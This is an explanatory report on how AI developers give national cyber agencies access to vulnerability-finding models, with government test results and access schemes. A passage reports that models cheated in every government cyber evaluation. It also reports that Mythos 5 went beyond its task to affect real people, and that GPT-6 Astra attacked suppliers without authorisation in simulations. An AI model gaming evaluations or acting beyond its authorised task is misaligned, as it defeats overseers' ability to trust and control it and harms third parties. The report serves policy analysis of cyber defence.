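# Cybersecurity partnerships between AI developers and national cyber agencies

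## Why national cyber agencies want vulnerability-finding AI

A cybersecurity partnership between an AI developer and a national cyber agency gives a government's network defenders early or less restricted use of an AI model that finds software flaws. A national cyber agency is the public body that defends a country's networks, such as CISA in the United States, the NCSC in the United Kingdom or ANSSI in France. These partnerships became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to chosen organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its competitor OpenAI has its own schemes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, which give vetted defenders security functions that the general public cannot use.

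What an agency gains from such access depends on how a software flaw gets from discovery to repair, and on who reaches it first.

### From discovery to patch

Three volunteers maintain docbadge, a fictional open-source library that reads the title and author's name from office documents. A tax authority uses it in the portal where citizens upload documents, and several hospital record systems contain it, though few of the people who run those systems know this. The code reserves memory for an author's name of 256 characters but never checks the name's length, so a longer name overwrites memory the program needs for something else. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who crafts the document carefully might be able to run their own code on the tax authority's server.

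The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. The prepared document is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the vulnerability. Neither word implies that any harm has happened. The flaw could remain in docbadge for fifteen years before anyone looks for it.

Suppose a tester at a cyber agency finds the flaw first and reports it only to the software's three volunteer maintainers. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The deadline is often 90 days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same flaw. An issuer authorized by the CVE Program reserves the number when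 it accepts the report or confirms the flaw, and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public, usually along with the fix. Microsoft, Apple and Google issue numbers for their own products, but three volunteers probably don't. If the volunteers never answered, the tester could get a number from an independent issuer and publish without them.

Suppose they do answer, and on day 40 they release a version of docbadge with the check in place. The tax authority installs it within a week. The hospitals take months, because they first have to learn that they have a copy and then wait for their supplier. Meanwhile, the fix puts them at risk, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the vulnerability was.

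A criminal group may find a flaw first and tell no one. The flaw is then a zero-day, which attackers know about or use before a fix exists, so called because the maintainers have had zero days to prepare. There is reason to think zero-days have become common among the flaws that attackers use. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, cites a Google estimate that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, meaning that exploitation now comes a week before disclosure on average. Large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to complete a round of patching.

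That average covers only exploited flaws, which are rare. Mosk counted 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, about 5,200 a month, and found that attackers exploited roughly 1% within two or three months of publication. A cyber agency therefore faces thousands of new entries every month, of which attackers will soon exploit perhaps fifty, and it wants someone on its own side to find those fifty first.

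### How a model searches code

Finding such flaws used to take a skilled researcher weeks. With Mythos Preview, as Mosk describes it, a person supplies a short instruction and access to the program. The model then reads the code, guesses where it may fail, tests the guess and writes a report, with little human guidance. On docbadge, it would read the code that handles incoming files, find a name length that the code doesn't check, try an overlong name on an isolated test machine, record the crash, and report its location and cause. If the program handled the long name, the model would drop that guess and try another.

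How well a model finds vulnerabilities depends heavily on whether a test can confirm them. Mosk notes from earlier research that models detect vulnerabilities poorly when they only read code without running it. Flaws that corrupt memory, like the one in docbadge, suit a model well because a crash or an automatic memory checker confirms them with almost no effort. A missing permission check that lets one patient open another patient's file causes no crash, so the model has to work out what the developers meant to allow, and no automatic test settles that. Much of the code in browsers, operating systems and network equipment is in languages without automatic memory management, so an agency can expect more from these models there than on the access rules of a benefits system.

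According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for this work; the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also sees attack skills as a by-product of general progress. If that is right, any sufficiently strong general model will have these skills, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose.

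CERT-EU had begun to discover this before Anthropic's announcement. Its staff used publicly available models to build a testing system in which several AI agents each look for a different family of flaws and add what they find to a shared store of knowledge. Each agent gets the whole target environment to experiment in, and the system drafts a patch for every confirmed flaw. CERT-EU reports that the system consistently finds real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications. Its post gives no counts, so it is better evidence that a public body can build such a system than of how many flaws the system finds. CERT-EU also concluded that any well-resourced adversary could build one.

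Vulnerability-finding models leave more work for defenders, who have to check every finding, than for attackers, who need only one that works. The models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, misjudge how serious a flaw is, or propose a patch that breaks something else.

### What government testers measured

Two government institutes measure how well AI models find vulnerabilities, though neither runs a country's cyber defences. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Their results from spring and summer 2026 no longer describe the best models, but they gave governments a measurement of Mythos Preview that did not come from the company supplying it.

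AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also tested the model on a whole intrusion, using a simulated corporate network it had built called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best.

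The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI gave the model access to the network at the outset, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary IT part and never really reached the machinery. The figures may be too low in one respect, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (units of text, each a few characters long, that developers use to measure and bill model use) while performance was still rising.

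OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Mythos Preview. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's hardest exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish The Last Ones. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

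CAISI published its comparison in July in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 possible stages of control that it reaches across all the flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

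On CAISI's set of capture-the-flag problems, however, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, with 70.5% against 65.6%. ExploitBench also gives the model a flaw to exploit, so it doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, which defenders need most. Building exploits does help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adds that scores on many of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum, so those tests could hardly have shown a gap. It still regards Mythos Preview as a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. An agency choosing between suppliers in the summer of 2026 could have justified either one, depending on which test it consulted.

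AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, is harder than The Last Ones, which contains a route that its designers put there for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design went through a security review and in which nobody planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

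AISI again had no security team watching the network. It ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The public version of the model would presumably refuse much of this work. Even so, in less than eight months, results went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a network with a planted route to 12 in 12 on a network without one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

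OpenAI has also rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's safety rules reserve it for a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In early August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, met this standard. *Path to Astra* (2026) gave it the rating three and a half weeks later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own run, but the company distrusted the result because of possible contamination, which usually means that a model has seen the test material in training. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra still did much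 better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days that had not been planted. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports a less extreme result, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the figures for Anthropic's later models come from Anthropic itself. It placed Mythos 5, from June, only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, and found that Mythos 5.1, from September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, which would be the first time Anthropic had left it out. The current Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards,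 mainly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Google's models are harder to place because CAISI's July table includes none of them, and no post in AISI's list up to 26 October 2026 is devoted to the cyber skills of one. CERT-EU credits Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender with 72 security fixes to open-source projects, but that count can't be compared with a test score.

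On 21 July AISI reported cheating by models in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes behind all of these numbers may owe more to shortcuts than to skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the test machines connected to the internet, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. An agency that wants to run such a model likewise needs to avoid leaving it connected to the internet by default.

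### Defensive agencies and signals intelligence agencies

A national cyber agency spends most of its time warning about new flaws, advising organisations, monitoring government systems and helping victims of attacks. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The NCSC runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections for organisations of any size. Both agencies mostly handle flaws that others have found. A vulnerability-finding model would let an agency look for flaws itself, first in the code it writes and then in the commercial and open-source products its government relies on. It could not fix most of the flaws it found, because the software belongs to others, but it could report them and write rules for detecting attacks until a patch was available.

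The advantage lasts only months. In the summer, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. People can use an open-weight model without vetting or an account, and they can remove its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in late July, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, well behind the leading American models' 28.5, but no model had finished the course until Mythos Preview did so that April. This is the strongest reason for an agency to want early access, because within a few months attackers can use similar tools to look for any vulnerabilities the agency has not found and got fixed.

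An agency might have other uses for a flaw, depending on which part of government it belongs to. ANSSI comes under the French prime minister and only defends, while other French services handle foreign intelligence and offensive operations. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency that collects foreign communications and may attack networks as well as defend them. Canada has a similar arrangement, with its Centre for Cyber Security inside the Communications Security Establishment. In the United States, CISA looks after civilian government networks, while the NSA both collects signals intelligence and helps to protect military and other national security systems.

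Suppose the tester who found the docbadge flaw works for ANSSI. Her only use for it is to get it fixed. If she worked on defense inside an intelligence agency, a colleague might point out that a foreign ministry also runs docbadge, and that the flaw would be more valuable unreported. Governments with this conflict use an equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Defenders inside an intelligence agency do benefit from working alongside people who watch foreign attackers every day. ANSSI is the simpler customer for the developer, but its promise doesn't bind other French government services, which could learn about a flaw.

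### Timeline of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, with twelve launch partners.
- April: AISI reports that Mythos Preview has completed The Last Ones.
- 30 April: AISI reports that GPT-5.5 performs at a similar level.
- 13 May: AISI reports that a newer Mythos Preview has also completed Cooling Tower.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, by Mosk's account.
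- 9 June: Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- June: The US government suspends foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a step that Cyber Security News attributes to concern over cyber risk.
- 16 June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model.
- 17 July: CAISI (2026) releases its assessment of GLM-5.2.
- 23 July: AISI and CAISI publish their joint test of Kimi K3.
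- 4 August: AISI discloses that Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during testing.
- 7 August: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.
- 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases the model, with extra protections, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- 9 September: ITPro reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release.
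- September: Duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents take effect under the EU Cyber Resilience Act.
- 28 September: AISI finds that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacks software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.
- 23 October: Anthropic and AISI publish their analyses of the Mythos 5 incident.
- Early November: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.
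- 1 December: AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

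## Choosing which agencies and countries get access

In April 2026, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview and had no application form, so a cyber agency that hadn't been chosen could only ask for access. OpenAI was already taking applications from anyone willing to prove their identity and explain their intended use. The two companies' procedures have since become more similar, but they still differ, and the US government takes part in decisions about Anthropic's highest level of access.

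### Project Glasswing: admission by invitation

Glasswing began with twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens*. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic selects each organisation, which must then meet the company's security requirements before it gets the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

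Anthropic selected organisations by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That test suits a company whose code runs in hospitals or power stations around the world. It suits a national cyber agency less well, because the agency is responsible for a whole country's networks but writes little of the software they run.

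Anthropic published no list of the new members. The Financial Times, relayed by TechCrunch and then by ComplexDiscovery, named 14 countries and two public bodies, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. Eight of the countries are in Europe (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. These are largely US allies and partner democracies. Anthropic refers to more than 15 countries, so at least two are missing from that list, and a country not named may still be taking part.

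### Trusted Access for Cyber: admission by verification

OpenAI asks applicants who they are, what security work they do, which tasks they want the model for and which account they will use. It then reviews the request and decides whether to grant access and at what level. OpenAI warns customers that a commercial contract does not guarantee the highest level of access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware, sorting reported flaws and checking patches. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

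OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model would not write an exploit for the flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built that attack and tested it on a practice server. An agency that only wants to confirm that a patch works needs the middle level, while the top level is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission.

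Government agencies that apply to OpenAI for access go through the same vetting as companies, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. In April OpenAI showed an earlier permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. That week it also began briefing other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply. It later promised to extend the programme to governments "at every level", as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported.

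Daybreak is OpenAI's wider cyber defence offering, and its admission rules come from Trusted Access. Under the June rules, approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or share it outside their organisation. An agency could test a hospital's systems with the hospital's explicit permission, but it could not let hospital staff use its account. Defenders without an account can buy products and services from security companies that build OpenAI's models into them through the Daybreak partner programme. The June rules predate GPT-5.6-Cyber and the GPT-6 models, so the model names in them are out of date.

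### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has its own application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it had one tier and covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
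| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

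A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weak points, can apply for the middle tier. It must give its name, its leader's name and a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, which can be recognised certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. The organisation must attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and runs background checks.

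Agencies should check what Anthropic means by internal use, which covers an applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure. The tester who found the docbadge flaw could do that work under any tier. If a hospital asked her agency to test its record system, the agency might need a second approval, for external use. Under that approval, agency staff run the model and the hospital sees only the finished report. Anthropic seems to have written this rule for commercial security firms, and it is unclear how it applies to a public body with a legal duty to protect others.

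An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed grounds on which an applicant might fail: its legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. None of these grounds excludes a country by name. The current rules no longer list them, though the company may still apply them. Anthropic is stricter about ownership. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate.

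Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A foreign agency that wants this access to rehearse attacks on its own country's power grid therefore needs approval from an American company, and the US government takes part in that decision. Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for current models.

### How CISA was admitted

Anthropic was already briefing CISA on Mythos Preview when it announced the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But later in April, two unnamed sources told Axios for its *Scoop* on CISA that the agency did not have access to the model.

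Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on 19 April, again from two unnamed sources, that the NSA had access to Mythos. The report was surprising because the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* noted that the Pentagon later confirmed it was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems. The NSA, which may have an interest in keeping flaws secret, therefore had the model before the agency whose only interest was in fixing them.

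Nobody has established why. CISA was short of staff, having lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not tell whether this turmoil had slowed the agency down. Others in government were also negotiating, including the Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, who was among the officials seeking access for civilian agencies in general.

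On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that gave CISA 30 days to issue directives widening access to the most capable models for state and local bodies and for infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals. CISA did not yet have full access to Mythos Preview. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got it about a week later but still had no clear guidance from the White House on using it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported that month in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that other agencies also complained about the lack of guidance.

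Three people told Reuters that by early July CISA was using the model to look for flaws in government code, according to The Next Web's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026). One of them said the work fell to the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across government. Neither CISA nor Anthropic has confirmed this, so the whole account of how CISA got access rests on unnamed sources. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA, which had early access, had lost Mythos 5 by late June.

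### How ENISA was admitted

The EU's experience is better documented because the European Commission put the outcome on record. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports member states' own cyber agencies but does not replace them. It had no access to the model when Glasswing launched, while Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing it.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups publicly asked the Commission to secure access to Mythos for ENISA. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The Commission said its AI Office would gain enforcement powers under the AI Act in August. Its spokesperson said it would then "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had already given the Commission access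 to one of its models.

Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press their case. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA's spokesperson confirmed the offer but said the two sides had yet to settle the conditions, The Next Web reported. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the talks concerned secure access on the European side. Neither party has published what they disagreed about.

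The US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. When the restrictions ended on 30 June, Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 for defensive use only. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

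OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. The Commission told Newman (2026) that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber (*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, while Mythos took five months from its announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

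It is unclear whether the AI Act helped secure access. Access came less than six weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they did, and the American restrictions then delayed access. The Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference. Powers to examine a model for risks also may not extend to using it to defend networks, so an agency elsewhere should be wary of relying on such powers to get access.

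### Governments and alliances known to have access

Few governments say which models their agencies use. The table below includes bodies that test models as well as those that defend networks, and it marks information from unnamed sources as "reported".

| Body | Developer and model | Date in 2026 | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NSA | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | By 19 April | Reported by Axios |
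| US: CISA | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About 10 June | Reported by DiMolfetta |
| US: Department of Defense | Anthropic, Mythos | Not stated | The Pentagon, according to Computing |
| US: CAISI (testing) | Anthropic, Mythos Preview; OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | By July | CAISI's published results |
| UK: AISI (testing) | Anthropic, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5; OpenAI, several models up to GPT-6.2 Astra | From April | AISI's published results |
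| UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand: agencies not named | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Axios reported briefings to sign them up; access unconfirmed |
| EU: European Commission | OpenAI, a new model | About May | IAPP |
| EU: ENISA | Anthropic, Mythos 5; OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra | By 10 September | Commission spokesperson, quoted by Newman |
| NATO | Anthropic, Mythos | June | Reported by the Financial Times, relayed by ComplexDiscovery |
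| Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India | Anthropic, Mythos | June | Same report: organisations in each country joined Glasswing, but it names no national agency |
| Poland, Ukraine, Singapore, Israel | No Glasswing member reported | – | Missing from the same report's incomplete list of countries |

A country can have a Glasswing member without its government having the model. The reported South Korean members are Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, which will look for flaws in their own products and networks. Likewise, nothing public indicates that ENISA's access extends to ANSSI or to Germany's cyber agency, the BSI. In Britain, the confirmed user is AISI, a research body, not the NCSC.

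### The argument for giving defenders access first

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, used the term "differential access" for the practice of equipping vetted defenders first. At the launch of Glasswing, an Anthropic official told Axios that it could give "a shot in the arm to defense" after a long period in which attackers had the advantage. The argument holds only if several things are true at once.

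Attack and defence depend on the same skills, so a developer cannot simply release a model that helps only with defence. This restricts general release less than it seemed to in the spring. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level models. A week later it released Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 but with dual-use security work blocked. The public gained most of the model's other abilities, but defenders still needed special access for the blocked work.

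Urgent early access for defenders also makes sense only if attackers don't yet have equally good models but will get them soon. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks, which suggests that Anthropic's estimate may have been too long.

The hardest condition to meet is that defenders fix the flaws they find before their head start runs out. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes it easy to produce suspected flaws, while the people needed to check them, write patches and ship new versions remain scarce. Anthropic agrees that this is now the bottleneck. Large vendors can assign more engineers to the work, an option the three volunteers behind docbadge don't have. Attackers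 would also have reason to steal a long list of confirmed but unfixed flaws.

Finally, the developer has to keep the model from reaching people it hasn't admitted. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, independent technology analyst Carmi Levy pointed to two earlier breaches involving Mythos and warned that more partners would give attackers more targets, according to ComplexDiscovery. Adding members allows more software to be fixed quickly, but it also creates more places from which the model or its findings can leak. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was over how to balance faster repairs against the risk of leaks.

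### Who decides, and who is left out

Even if the argument holds, it leaves open who should choose the defenders. In Glasswing, a private company chose them, and its choices affected which countries could search their own systems first. ENISA needed five months, an official visit and considerable parliamentary pressure to get access. A smaller country could not easily have applied as much pressure.

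Anthropic has replied that it intends to expand Glasswing's geographical reach much further, and that it is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible. It also emphasises that many members maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. When such a member fixes a flaw, the patch also protects users in countries that were never invited. This is a good answer for browsers, operating systems and libraries like docbadge, but it doesn't help with code that a tax authority wrote for its own portal, which no foreign vendor will scan.

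OpenAI publishes criteria for access instead of selecting partners itself, so an agency in Warsaw or Singapore can at least apply and knows roughly what the company will ask. Yet OpenAI keeps plenty of discretion, because it also weighs "risk considerations" and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A foreign agency therefore depends on a company's judgement whether Anthropic is choosing partners or OpenAI is assessing applications, and neither scheme gives a rejected government an outside body to appeal to. For Anthropic's top tier, the agency must also satisfy the US government.

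The other complaint is that too few organisations have access. Glasswing had about 200 members after June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Glasswing had therefore reached about one in a thousand at best. OpenAI made this its main criticism in April, when it told Nextgov/FCW that it did not want to confine such capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners" (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, cited local water utilities as an example of who would benefit from wider access. Neither company's programme would satisfy Pesoli and colleagues, who argue that defenders cannot safely depend on a few suppliers, for reasons of cost, access, the ability to audit the tools and strategic independence.

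Anthropic responded in August by sharing the model's results without giving direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argued that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or an alert has far less chance to misuse it. Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside its own code scanner and working with security firms to put it into theirs. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. A hospital can benefit from this without being vetted itself. An agency that wants to run its own investigations benefits less, because it can't question the model or follow up on an odd result.

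A week later OpenAI published an open letter signed by over 120 companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. They also want hospitals, water utilities and local governments to receive defensive AI and practical help through trusted security firms, and they say AI developers should provide access, money and training. The letter's closest statement on who should decide about access is that "no single company should control the future". It sets no sums or deadlines, and many signatories sell the products it recommends, so it is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what defenders will receive.

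Anthropic's October rules did more to address the complaint about numbers. A volunteer who maintains docbadge can now apply, with a passport, a phone camera and a paid account, for Defense Access to use Mythos to confirm and sort reported flaws. Developing exploits still requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations.

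## Agreeing what is supplied and where the model runs

Once a developer agrees to give an agency access to a model, the two sides have to settle what the developer will supply, on what terms, and whose computers will run the model. ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating conditions after Anthropic offered the agency a place in Glasswing. The records of an agency's sessions are likely to cause the most disagreement, because the developer wants to check them for misuse and they describe the agency's unfixed security flaws.

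### What a developer can supply

Access to a model is the simplest thing to supply. In September OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*). CERT-UA, the country's incident response team, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

An agency should name the model version it wants, because the ordinary versions refuse much security work. OpenAI has supplied its cyber models to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (EconoTimes, 2026). The French agency is ANSSI, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026).

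Developers also give out usage credits, which pay for a set amount of model use. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits, though to organisations that secure open-source software rather than to cyber agencies. Credits suit a trial, but an agency that comes to depend on the model will need other funding when the credits run out.

A developer can supply engineers and threat intelligence as part of a larger package. On 8 October Anthropic announced its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, part of a wider cyber mission that it called a "long-term commitment". The programme combines Claude models, Anthropic's engineers and its threat research with the expertise of companies such as CrowdStrike, Dragos and Rockwell Automation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. An agency could learn something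 new from the threat research, because a developer sees how people try to misuse its models, while an agency mostly sees attacks that reach the networks it watches.

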